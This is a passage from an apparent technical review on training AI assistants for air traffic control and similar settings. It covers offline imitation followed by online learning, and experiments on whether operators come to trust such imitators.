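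When a pre-trained agent replaced the expert as a new agent's partner, the pair rarely reached the hole. Koutrintzes and colleagues take this as a sign that the human expert is essential. A frozen agent cannot adjust to a beginner's mistakes as a person can, but letting it keep learning did not help either, so the expert must have contributed more than a willingness to adjust. The study did not separately measure how the experts changed, and it included no novices, although its purpose was to prepare agents for them.

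Broad and colleagues measured human skill after the machine's help had ended. The ten people who flew the lunar lander alone from the start succeeded in 34% of unassisted flights, compared with 46% for the ten who had flown with assistance first (p = 0.06). In the hardest environment, the success rates were 0% and 18%, a statistically significant difference. But the second group had also practiced more before flying alone. The experiment would have needed a third group, with the same amount of practice but no help, to tell whether the assistance itself improved their skill.

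## Training on recordings first and with the operator afterwards

A person and an untrained agent can learn to roll a ball across a tray together because mistakes in the early games do no harm. Nobody would let an untrained program learn beside an air traffic controller, so the natural plan is to train it on recordings until it is reasonably competent, then let it keep learning as it works with the controller.

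### Four stages

1. Offline training. Engineers train a policy on the archive by cloning, inverse RL or offline reinforcement learning. The purpose is basic competence without any experiment on real traffic.
2. Tests without authority. The policy first controls simulated traffic. It then receives live radar data in the control room, but its proposals only go into a file (often called shadow mode). The simulator should expose compounding errors, and the shadow test should show whether the policy copes with present-day traffic.
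3. Supervised use. The policy makes proposals or acts, and the controller corrects it. This protects the traffic and produces data from situations that the program itself brings about.
4. Learning from outcomes. The program adjusts to results such as delay or time inside the safety buffer. Only this stage aims to take it beyond what the operator does.

The shadow test has the same weakness as a test on held-out recordings, because the controller created every situation in it. It can also miss rare faults. If a program makes a dangerous proposal on average once in 10,000 decisions, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 shadow decisions contain none. Even with 30,000 decisions, the chance of seeing none is 5%.

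Learning from outcomes also changes the policy, so the robot no longer runs the version that passed the earlier tests. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a repeated cycle of collecting a batch of experience, updating the policy offline and validating it on the robot. Engineers can then check each version separately, which they couldn't do if the policy changed after every action. The overview recommends reporting failure recovery, human intervention rate and safety incidents as well as success.

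None of the systems described below has gone through all four stages with a professional controller or dispatcher. Most come from driving and robotics, where researchers have tested some of these stages.

### The design in the AI4REALNET position paper

In their 2024 position paper, Mussi and colleagues propose a co-learning design that connects the six internal models introduced earlier. The operator sets the team and taxonomy models through the interface, and these feed into the communication model. The "theory of mind" model of the operator and the machine's self-model feed into the task model, which interacts with the environment.

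For example, a controller might repeatedly reject proposals that send aircraft through the northern half of a sector. The theory of mind model should detect this pattern, and the task model should then propose other routes. The design specifies that one model passes information to the other, but not what the machine should infer from a rejection or how much its proposals should change. Mussi and colleagues call the concept merely descriptive and deliberately leave the architecture and algorithms to later work in the project. The design doesn't include training offline first and then online.

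In its discussion of interfaces, the paper describes a process closer to the staged sequence. The AI first analyses selected manual actions, then starts to propose such actions or even execute them. The operator sees its decisions on an ecological interface, a display of the physical limits and rules that constrain any decision. If traffic flows badly in strong winds, for example, the operator can check whether the AI has taken the wind into account. The operator can therefore learn about the AI while training it.

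Mussi and colleagues also want the machine to learn from signals that the operator doesn't send on purpose. Researchers already use measurements such as heart rate variability to study grid operators and controllers, but most of these studies don't feed the results back to the machine. The measurements would be hard to interpret as feedback, since stress might come from a bad proposal or from a difficult situation that the machine is handling well.

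According to CORDIS, by September 2025 the project had built software interfaces for learning in both directions and an interactive optimiser for dividing up airspace. The project's test protocols cover workload and trust, but CORDIS reports no trial of the staged sequence.

### Why performance can fall when online training begins

A policy that works well after offline training can get worse as soon as it starts learning online. One cause is wrong value estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain. Suppose controllers in a certain conflict always tell an aircraft to turn or climb, and these actions have true values of −2 and −3. Flying straight on would be worth −20, but the log has no examples of it. If the offline learner estimates its value as −1, because flying straight on is usually best in quiet traffic, the policy will choose it. The program can correct the estimate only after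 trying the action.

A cloned policy has a different problem, because cloning doesn't produce value estimates. If engineers then add reinforcement learning, the value network starts with random estimates. The first updates push the policy towards actions that have high estimates by chance, which can ruin a good policy before the network has learned anything useful.

A drop after imitation can have a third cause, which better estimates wouldn't prevent. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to a possible mismatch between the designer's reward and human preferences. If a driver keeps a wide gap behind lorries and the reward counts only progress, speed and collisions, reinforcement learning may teach the policy to close the gap. The reward may then rise while the policy loses something the driver cared about.

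### Staying close to the recordings

AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic), which Ashvin Nair and colleagues introduced in 2020, limits how far an update can move the policy. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better an action is than some common baseline in the same situation. The exact update is:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(A(s, a) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The temperature λ controls how strongly the advantages affect the policy. Suppose a log contains three ways to resolve a conflict, with advantages measured against the most common one.

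| Instruction | Recorded probability | Advantage | After update, λ = 1 | After update, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.70 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Climb | 0.10 | −1 | 0.03 | nearly 0 |

For λ = 1, the three products are 0.700, 0.544 and 0.037. Dividing each by their sum, 1.281, gives the new probabilities. The average advantage rises from 0.10 to about 0.40, or to 0.94 at the lower temperature.

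The lower temperature looks much better because the example assumes that the advantages are correct. If a clone chooses the right instruction 95% of the time, but an untrained value network wrongly rates the alternative 1 higher, one update reduces the 95% to 87% at λ = 1 and to 26% at λ = 0.25. Engineers can avoid some of this damage by keeping the clone fixed while the value network learns to evaluate it.

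The formula gives the policy that maximises advantage minus a penalty for departing from the old policy, where the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) recall this result in *π*0.6* before presenting their own method.

An action with a recorded probability of zero stays at zero whatever its advantage, because the formula multiplies the two. The exact update can therefore only redistribute probability among actions the old policy already takes. A neural network may still give other actions some probability, for instance because a bell curve over turning angles also covers angles nobody chose.

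Offline reinforcement learning can also protect against wrong guesses by making its estimates conservative, as CQL does. If the estimates are too low, this creates a new problem online. Suppose a controller's usual instruction is worth −4, but conservative training estimates it at −20. The program tries a poor alternative, which is worth −10. The alternative now looks better than the usual instruction, so the policy switches to it and performance falls.

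Cal-QL, which Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues published in 2023, stops the conservative penalty from pushing estimates below the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the log. If that value is −4, an alternative worth −10 no longer looks like an improvement. Calculating the reference policy's value requires rewards in the log.

RLPD, which Philip Ball and colleagues published in the same year, mixes old and new data instead. Each training batch takes half its samples from the log and half from new experience. If samples were drawn at random from 100,000 logged steps and 1,000 new ones, only about 1% of each batch would be new. The equal split lets the program learn from recent mistakes without losing what it learned from the log. However, RLPD skips offline training, so its policy starts untrained. That makes it unsuitable for a control room unless the early learning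 takes place in a simulator.

### Cloning that leaves room for exploration

Online training may not be able to improve even a good clone. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show that a clone may never take some of the actions that the demonstrator takes. If a controller uses an instruction in 5% of cases and the log contains ten examples of the situation, there is a 60% chance that the instruction is missing from those examples. A clone that copies the recorded frequencies would then never give that instruction.

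Wagenmaker and colleagues construct two tasks in which, with too few recordings, at least half of all possible datasets produce a clone whose actions can't be recombined into a policy nearly as good as the demonstrator's. Letting the clone act for longer doesn't help, because it never tries the action that would show which of the two tasks it is in.

The required property is called demonstrator action coverage. A coverage of 0.1 means that the clone takes every action at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator uses an instruction in 20% of cases, the clone must use it in at least 2%. The clone may then need 50 attempts on average to produce the instruction once, while the demonstrator needs five.

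Posterior behavioural cloning models the uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. Suppose ten recordings of a conflict contain seven left turns, three right turns and no climbs. A normal clone assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0. If every possible set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, averaging over the sets that remain plausible adds one to each count:

(7 + 1)/13 = 0.62, (3 + 1)/13 = 0.31, (0 + 1)/13 = 0.08

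With 700 left turns, 300 right turns and still no climbs, the probability of climbing is only about 0.001. The policy therefore explores less and stays closer to the operator where the log contains more evidence. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their method can achieve the coverage cloning lacks while performing no worse than cloning before online training, up to constant factors. They also report that the policy improves more efficiently on simulated and real robots.

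The climb missing from the air traffic log might be a useful option that is absent by chance, or something no controller would ever do. The counts can't be used to tell which, so exploration has to be made safe some other way. Mussi and colleagues mention shielding, in which a logical description of the task prohibits dangerous actions. A shield could keep the extra exploration within rules such as the minimum distance between aircraft, but someone has to write those rules correctly.

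### Updating only in unfamiliar situations

Another way to protect a trained policy is to change it only when it meets situations unlike those in its training data. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (Yoon and Seo, 2026) does this with a framework called RAIL. During offline training, RAIL weights recordings of unknown quality by how closely they resemble an expert's, as DWBC does. If the discriminator gives a decision a probability d of coming from the expert, the weight is d/(1 − d). A decision with d = 0.8 therefore counts four times as much as one with d = 0.5.

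Online, RAIL estimates how likely each situation is under the training data. If unfamiliar situations persist for more than a fixed number of steps, it treats its own recent decisions as another dataset of unknown quality and trains on them with the same kind of weights, without needing an expert to label them.

The tests used four simulated robots and added random noise to their observations. On the hopping robot, ordinary cloning and RAIL's offline policy scored about the same without noise, at 95.0 and 94.5. With the strongest noise, cloning scored 10.5 and RAIL's policy scored 62.2. In the online tests, updating only in unfamiliar situations worked better than updating all the time and reduced training time by about 54%.

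These results support the idea of selective updates, but no human demonstrated, supervised or worked with the robots, so the study did not test trust. Random noise is also a milder form of novelty than a new traffic pattern after an airport closes a runway. The discriminator scores the policy's new decisions by their resemblance to expert recordings, and this score is least informative in situations the expert never recorded. In a control room, it seems more sensible for the system to ask the controller when it detects an unfamiliar situation.

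*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also trains offline and then online, but starts with unlabelled recordings from people or programs of unknown skill. Its method alternates between scoring the demonstrations and training on those scores, then refines the scoring online. The reported advantage is greatest when expertise is low. With an archive of recordings from many controllers, the method would avoid the need to grade the controllers first.

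### Driving with a person at the wheel

HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), a driving method from 2022, lets a person take over whenever the program drives badly. It learns, without any reward from the environment, to give the person's actions higher values than the actions they replaced and to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. In simulated traffic, programs trained this way, with a limited amount of human control, drove better than programs trained by standard reinforcement or imitation learning. The evidence covers driving performance, safety and human effort, but not the person's trust.

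Li and colleagues combine this kind of learning with a later stage in which the program improves on its own. In the first stage, a person watches a simulated car and can take over with a steering wheel. When the person takes over, the program gives a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it would have taken. It spreads these values back to earlier steps without using any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step just before a rejected action gets about −0.9, and the step before that gets about −0.81.

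A separate network learns how much reward each action will earn and how uncertain that estimate is. The second stage begins only when this uncertainty is low enough, the driving policy has settled and a minimum number of steps has passed. The program then makes a copy of the human-guided policy and trains the copy on the reward. It keeps the original as a fallback. At each step it calculates the probability that the copy's action is better:

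P = Φ( (Q_r − Q_g) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²) )

Q_r and Q_g are the estimated rewards of the copy's action and the human-guided action, σ_r and σ_g are their uncertainties, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose both uncertainties are 1 and the program requires 95% confidence. If the estimated reward of the copy's action is higher by 1, P is 76%, so the program uses the human-guided action. If it is higher by 3, P is 98%, so the program uses the copy's action.

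This reduces the risk from unreliable estimates and keeps the human-guided policy from being overwritten. But "better" still means earning more of the designer's reward. If the reward leaves out the gap behind lorries, the program can assign 98% confidence to an action the driver would dislike.

The first stage lasted 50,000 steps, or about an hour, and the person controlled roughly 15,000 of those steps. The second lasted another 950,000 steps without further human control. For comparison, the offline methods had 50,000 steps of recorded human driving.

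| Driver | Human steps | Success rate | Crashes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, in the recordings | – | 97% | 0.39 |
| Behaviour cloning | 50,000 | 0% | 0.12 |
| CQL | 50,000 | 9% | 1.45 |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 30% | 2.10 |
| Li and colleagues, first stage | 15,000 | 83% | 0.31 |
| Li and colleagues, both stages | 15,000 | 91% | 0.16 |

The second stage improved both success and safety, so there was no lasting drop. The final program also scored higher than the person on the designer's overall measure, with a reward of 392.9 compared with 377.5, but it reached its destination less often.

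While learning, the program also had about 36 crashes or other safety violations in the first stage and 140 in the second. The rate fell from about 0.7 to 0.15 per thousand steps, but 140 would be unacceptable outside a simulator. Li and colleagues also ran road tests, and the simulator results show why they would need a well-trained policy first.

The comparison with cloning is less convincing, because a success rate of zero after training on 100 recorded episodes of good driving is surprisingly low and may partly reflect how the clone was built. The experiment also began with takeovers rather than old recordings, so it doesn't test whether a policy trained on such recordings makes a good starting point. The researchers measured rewards, crashes, success and human effort, but not trust.

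### Robots that learn from corrections

Sirius, which Huihan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, retrains a robot's policy on the growing record of its supervised work. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as weighting the data by an approximation of human trust, with more weight on corrections and less on the robot's actions shortly before a takeover. Real people supervised the robot, and success rates were higher than with earlier methods. But the method infers trust from when people took over rather than measuring it.

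HIL-SERL, from Jianlan Luo and colleagues in 2024, relies more on outcomes. The operator first gives some demonstrations and helps to train a program that recognises success and provides the reward. The robot then practises, learning from a mixture of old and new data as in RLPD, while the operator watches and steers it out of dead ends or unsafe positions. On real manipulation tasks, the robots reached very high success rates within hours and worked faster than robots trained by behavioural cloning. The study measured success and speed, but not trust.

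More recent work varies the amount of human effort at each stage. *BEE* (2026), which includes HIL-SERL among the methods it compares, trained the base policy on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task and used only a small fraction as much robot data for online learning. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AutoSERL, which generates its own guidance and recoveries from a single demonstration. AutoSERL matched HIL-SERL on six tasks that involve contact, using two kinds of robot, without an operator standing by to correct it.

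AutoSERL's result suggests that operators contributed to such tasks largely by helping the robot explore. A program can replace that help when the robot's success is easy to detect. In air traffic, a controller's correction may also reflect a preference about delay or workload that no success detector measures. Removing the operator there would save effort, but it would also lose this information and the operator's chance to learn.

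### From demonstrations to experience in large robot models

The newest systems apply this sequence to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Amin and colleagues, of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, first trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They then added demonstrations of a particular task, let the robot attempt it, and trained the model again on everything collected so far. Expert teleoperators watched some of the attempts and corrected mistakes.

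Their method, RECAP, learns a value function from how long successful attempts took. Each step has a reward of −1, and failure adds a large penalty. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage of those ten steps is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot progressed faster than predicted. If the second prediction is 95, the advantage is −10 − 95 + 100 = −5.

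RECAP then labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of action and receives the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, engineers set the label to positive. RECAP can therefore use poor actions to learn what separates good behaviour from bad, unlike methods that give those actions almost no weight. Each round restarts from the original pre-trained model, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent gradual drift.

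Training on experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. This is strong evidence that a policy trained on demonstrations can improve further in the physical world. The two main measures were success rate and successes per hour, and neither measures whether the teleoperators came to trust the robot or learned anything from it.

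RECAP labels every human correction as positive, so it shares HG-DAgger's assumption that experts correct well. Amin and colleagues themselves doubt that corrections are consistently good, and say that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. Like RECAP, *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, but it doesn't assume that a correction is a particularly good action.

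Amin and colleagues update the model between rounds of data collection, whereas Gu and colleagues update theirs while the robot is working. Their system, TIDE, records whether the person or the policy produced each action, and trains on sequences of 50 actions, each from a single source. The policy takes the source as an extra input, which engineers set to "human" when the robot acts alone. TIDE has no value function. It keeps only attempts that the operator confirms as successful, so it can't learn directly from failed ones.

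TIDE gives new data five times the weight of the original demonstrations. It updates the policy after every five accepted attempts, and the robot switches to the new version only between attempts. The whole session took less than an hour for each of four two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a chain.

TIDE outperformed both the starting policy and a policy trained on a matching amount of additional demonstrations. To separate the value of corrections from that of immediate updates, the researchers also collected corrections for the same length of time with a fixed policy and trained it afterwards. This performed about as well as TIDE, so the corrections seem to explain the improvement. Updating during the session let the operator work with a better robot sooner.

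Real operators supervised the robot, and the share of steps they controlled fell over the session. Gu and colleagues used this share to measure supervision effort and tested the robot's own ability separately, in 20 attempts per task without takeovers. They did not measure trust, or whether operators noticed that the robot's behaviour had changed between attempts.

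## Whether imitation followed by adaptation earns operators' trust

Gu and colleagues recorded a falling share of human control, but this does not measure trust, since the operators may have been watching less. To find out whether an AI that imitates operators and then adapts earns their trust, researchers have to measure trust separately and decide what would justify it.

### What trust means and how to measure it

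*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis on advice for air traffic controllers, defines trust in automation in the most common way, as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. People don't always act on this attitude, so researchers also need to measure behaviour.

| Term | Meaning | Usual measure |
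|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude itself | Questionnaires |
| Acceptance | Agreeing to use a particular proposal or system | Share of proposals accepted, rejected or changed |
| Reliance | Acting on the AI's output, or leaving a task to it | How often people follow it, check it or take over |
| Calibrated trust | Reliance that matches how reliable the AI is in the case at hand | Reliance on correct output compared with reliance on wrong output |

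Acceptance rates can hide poor calibration, because a controller who can't tell good proposals from bad may accept as many as one who can. Suppose two controllers each receive 90 good proposals and 10 bad ones, and each accepts 90 in total. The first rejects eight bad proposals and two good ones, so two bad proposals go through. The second rejects one bad proposal and nine good ones, so nine bad proposals go through.

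Westin also distinguishes a person's stable tendency to use or avoid automation from the trust they keep revising as they watch a particular system. On the first day with a new system, operators have only the stable tendency to guide them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, point out that a controller might avoid using a system they don't yet trust, and so miss the experience they need to trust it.

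### The argument from imitation to trust

Imitation looks like a way out of this trap. The argument has four premises:

1. Operators accept advice that resembles what they would do themselves.
2. An imitator acts like its demonstrators, so operators can predict it from the first day.
3. If the AI then improves gradually, operators keep the trust they have formed.
4. The AI deserves that trust.

If the first three premises are true and the last is false, the plan produces an AI that operators trust too much.

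People who know control rooms find the first premise plausible. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, who work for the French grid operator RTE, argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that the usual methods from operational research, the mathematics of planning and optimisation, are less acceptable to operators because they ignore operators' experience and preferred way of thinking. Their claim is a professional judgement, but air traffic researchers have tested the idea in experiments.

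### Advice that resembles the operator's own

Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst ran the MUFASA project to find out whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. They had no such machine, so they used recordings of the controllers' own solutions. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees near the end of their training, first resolved simulated conflicts by hand. In the fourth week of the study, they faced the same conflicts again, on rotated maps with renamed waypoints.

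This time the controllers received advice that they believed came from a computer. Half of it replayed their own earlier solutions, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. These results support the idea that operators accept a system's solutions more often when it solves problems the way they do, a match Westin calls "strategic conformance".

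However, the controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page on the follow-up project, gives the number as 61.) A replay copies the individual controller perfectly, so controllers might reject about a quarter of even an excellent clone's proposals. A clone trained on a pooled archive would probably do worse. If half of its proposals matched the controller's own solution and half matched a colleague's, controllers would accept about 66% of them, based on these figures.

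Traffic level affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. Heavy traffic doesn't make the advice better, so part of the acceptance probably reflected haste rather than trust, though busy controllers may also welcome help more.

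Westin, Borst and Hilburn then investigated why controllers reject their own solutions. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, resolved the same conflict four times without knowing it was the same. Their solutions looked more consistent when described in less detail. Only three controllers reliably turned the same aircraft to the right, but eleven were consistent in whether they steered an aircraft behind or in front of the other.

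The second result is weaker than it looks, because three matching choices out of four were enough to count as consistent. A controller who chose between the two at random would reach this standard 62.5% of the time, so about nine of the fourteen would have seemed consistent by chance. However, Westin found a similar pattern across all the thesis's simulations, with controllers fairly consistent about whether to pass in front or behind but inconsistent about the direction and size of the turn.

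This matters for cloning because a log records the turns a controller made but not the method behind them. A clone may learn that a controller turns an aircraft 15 degrees right in a certain kind of conflict. If the other aircraft is slightly slower than in the recorded conflicts, the same turn might take the first aircraft in front of it instead of behind. The clone would then have copied the recorded action closely but missed what the controller would recognise as their own way of working.

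The follow-up study gave little further support for the effect of conformance. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals of either kind. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance rates can overstate agreement.

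### Personal models in the MAHALO project

The later MAHALO project replaced the replays with advice from models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed the responses of 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand and, several weeks later, received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own preferences, group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice came from a reinforcement learning program that used no controller data.

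The researchers planned to train a separate network for each controller, but 36 conflicts were too few, so they built the personal models from patterns in each controller's repeated solutions. An earlier study with twelve novices did train personal networks, which were most accurate for the most consistent people.

Controllers rated how far they agreed with each proposal.

| Simulation | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
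|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | Optimised | Personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | No significant overall difference | |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimised | Group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group | Optimised |

Imitation did not reliably produce agreement, since personal advice did not come first everywhere. In the first Italian conflict, controllers tended to rate the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. People may well prefer advice that resembles their own solutions, but a model built from their recorded behaviour doesn't always provide it.

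One reason is the distance at which the two aircraft would pass each other. The optimised advice used a target of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers who already preferred a similar distance generally responded better to the advice. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers set this distance while the program optimises the rest. Setting one number would also take far less data than building a complete model of the controller.

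The project also varied how much the display explained. The lowest level showed only the proposed direction, the next added a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, and the highest also stated the program's target distance. More explanation did not significantly increase acceptance overall, and the trend was slightly negative. Showing the target distance let controllers see that they disagreed with it. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers decide whether a proposal suits the situation, even if controllers then accept fewer proposals, which supports aiming for calibrated trust rather than acceptance.

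### Making an assistant more human

Another way to test the value of resemblance is to retrain a competent assistant on human behaviour. *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026) reports two studies that did this. In the first, 20 people tried to balance a virtual pendulum on a display that made its position hard to judge, while an assistant suggested which way to push the joystick. Mannan then retrained the assistants on moments when earlier participants had disagreed with them.

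When participants compared an original assistant with its retrained version, 70% preferred the retrained one and 15% preferred the original. The share who reported low or no trust fell from 40% to 25%. But participants always used the retrained version second, so some of the preference may have come from practice.

Their behaviour also differed from their answers. They followed the retrained assistants 7% less often than the others. They disagreed most often with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning, yet followed its suggestions most, about 53% of the time. They disagreed far less with an assistant trained on human data but followed it only 32% of the time. Mannan could only estimate these rates from whether people moved the joystick in the suggested direction within 0.45 seconds, and only four people rated each type after the second session. Still, choosing an assistant by preference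 alone would have led to a different choice than using reliance alone.

In the second study, 26 people flew through a series of waypoints in a flight simulator. The forms of help included an arrow pointing to the next waypoint and a "ghost plane" that showed the manoeuvres an AI would make. After the first session, Mannan used adversarial inverse RL to retrain this AI on the participants' own flights.

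| Assistance | Mean trust rating |
|---|---|
| Arrow | 5.50 |
| Ghost plane, original | 3.73 |
| Ghost plane, retrained on human flights | 3.38 |
| Retrained ghost plane, shown only when needed | 4.00 |

Trust fell slightly after retraining, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.195). Showing the ghost plane only when the pilot seemed to need it raised trust significantly compared with showing it all the time. The arrow did best by a wide margin, although it contained no model of how people fly.

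Mannan concludes from the whole dissertation that people prefer to trust AI that behaves more like a human, and that behaving this way sometimes makes the AI perform worse. The first study partly supports the claim about preference, but the trust ratings in the second study don't.

### Whether operators can predict an imitator

Resemblance might matter mainly because it makes a partner predictable. In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues studied how people work with programs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints, so they have to work out why a partner gave each one. Participants played with a program that followed hand-written rules and with one trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

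The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner, rating it higher on nearly every subjective measure, including trust and teamwork. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) cites this result to warn that even state-of-the-art agents can be frustrating teammates.

This supports the idea that people value a partner they can understand, but the preferred program did not imitate its human partners. Clear rules can make a program predictable without demonstrations, and imitation doesn't guarantee predictability. Suppose that in a pooled archive, 60% of controllers turn an aircraft left in a certain conflict and 40% turn it right. If the clone chooses at random with these probabilities, nobody can predict its choice more than 60% of the time, however long they work with it. If it always takes the more common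 action, controllers can soon learn to expect a left turn, even if they would have turned right.

A clone is also least predictable in unfamiliar traffic, where prediction matters most. In familiar traffic it will usually do what controllers do. But its own errors can lead it into unfamiliar traffic, where it may do something no controller has ever done, and an operator who expects human behaviour will then be wrong. Researchers could test predictability directly by asking controllers to predict the AI's actions in both kinds of traffic and counting the correct answers.

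Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle studied how trust changes while a machine is still learning. In their 2023 experiment, 220 people taught a simulated robot over 15 trials. Participants adjusted their trust from trial to trial based on how well the robot had just done and how hard the next task was. They came to see the robot as more trustworthy in general as they saw more evidence, especially if it learned quickly. But only people who had taught the faster-learning robots became more willing to rely on the robot for new tasks.

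These people were not professional operators, and they saw clear results after every trial, whereas a controller often can't tell whether a rejected proposal would have worked better. But the experiment suggests that visible progress can build trust even if the robot performs poorly at first, so imitation may not be the only way to begin.

### What updates do to the team

The third premise can fail because an AI that makes fewer mistakes after an update isn't always easier to trust. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a person who works with an AI learns where it goes wrong, and that an update can make that knowledge out of date.

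Suppose an operator and an AI handle 100 cases. The old AI is wrong in 20, but the operator has learned to catch every one of these errors, so the team gets all 100 right. An update then reduces the AI's errors to 15. Five of these are old errors that the operator still catches. The other ten occur in cases the AI used to get right, so the operator doesn't check them. The team now gets only 90 cases right, even though the AI alone has improved from 80 to 85.

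Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as follows:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Here it is 70/80, or 87.5%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three prediction tasks, and proposed penalizing errors during training in cases the previous version got right. In the example, the resulting AI might make 18 errors, only two of them new. It would get 82 cases right, fewer than after the first update, but the team would get 98 right.

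Applying the penalty requires knowing the correct answers. A log records what the operator did, and treating that as correct would also penalise the AI for avoiding the operator's mistakes. If the AI is meant to outperform the operators it imitates, someone has to decide which of its departures from their actions are improvements.

Small updates alone don't solve the problem. Methods such as AWAC limit how far the policy can move, but an update that changes only 1% of the policy's decisions could still introduce a serious error in each changed decision. The operator also needs time to learn the new pattern of mistakes before the next update arrives.

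Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose a plan very close to imitation followed by adaptation. A new system would begin with advice that closely matches the controller's own methods. As trust and use develop, it would gradually offer different and ideally better solutions, becoming a kind of trainer. They present this as a hypothetical guideline and did not test it. Bansal and colleagues' result suggests that researchers testing it should check, after each step away from the controller's methods, whether the controller still accepts the system's advice and still catches its errors.

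### Agreement as evidence that the AI is right

An imitator may not deserve operators' trust even if they accept it, can predict it and can cope with its updates. Cloning preserves habits that most demonstrators have in common, so the imitator can share their blind spots. When it agrees with an operator, both may be making the same mistake.

Suppose 100 cases each have two possible answers, and the operator and the AI each get ten cases wrong. The fewer of those errors they share, the more likely an answer is to be right when they agree on it.

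| Errors shared | Agree and right | Agree and wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 81 | 1 | 18 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 94.4% |
| 10 (perfect imitation) | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90.0% |

The AI is equally accurate in all three rows. When its errors are independent of the operator's, it disagrees with the operator in nine of the ten cases where the operator is wrong, which gives the operator a reason to look again. A perfect imitator never disagrees with the operator, so it adds no information to the operator's judgement. It would also have the highest acceptance rate, so judging the systems by acceptance would favour it.

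The conformance experiments can't show whether controllers would notice unsafe advice. In MUFASA and its follow-up, the researchers told participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, so accepting it was always safe. Westin warns that a system matched to a person can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs, and considers this an ethical problem for designers.

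One argument for imitation is that operators are better at judging familiar methods. A controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other knows how much room this takes and can quickly see that a proposed turn is too small. An optimiser's unusual solution might be correct but impossible to check in the few seconds available. The MUFASA response times are consistent with this argument, since controllers were faster both to accept and to reject proposals based on their own solutions.

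The reply is convincing when the method is sound and the AI applies it badly. It is much less convincing when the method is wrong, because a controller who has always used it has no reason to suspect it. Faster responses could also mean that controllers are checking less carefully. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by including some wrong advice, half of it in the controller's own style, and comparing how often controllers catch each kind.

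Recent work on AI for air traffic controllers has not yet established whether imitation followed by adaptation earns operators' trust. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), for example, describes a validation method and reports preliminary results from expert reviews and initial tests. Expert reviews can show whether an agent's methods seem sensible, but measuring calibrated trust also requires cases in which the agent is wrong and the controller has to notice.

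Over time, operators may lose the ability to notice an assistant's mistakes. Marot and colleagues warned in 2020 that persuasive recommendations could lead grid operators to rely too heavily on an assistant and gradually lose their expertise. They recommended regular training and manual problem-solving. An assistant that imitates operators might make this loss of expertise harder to see, because operators would find little to object to in its proposals.

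### Alarms for low confidence

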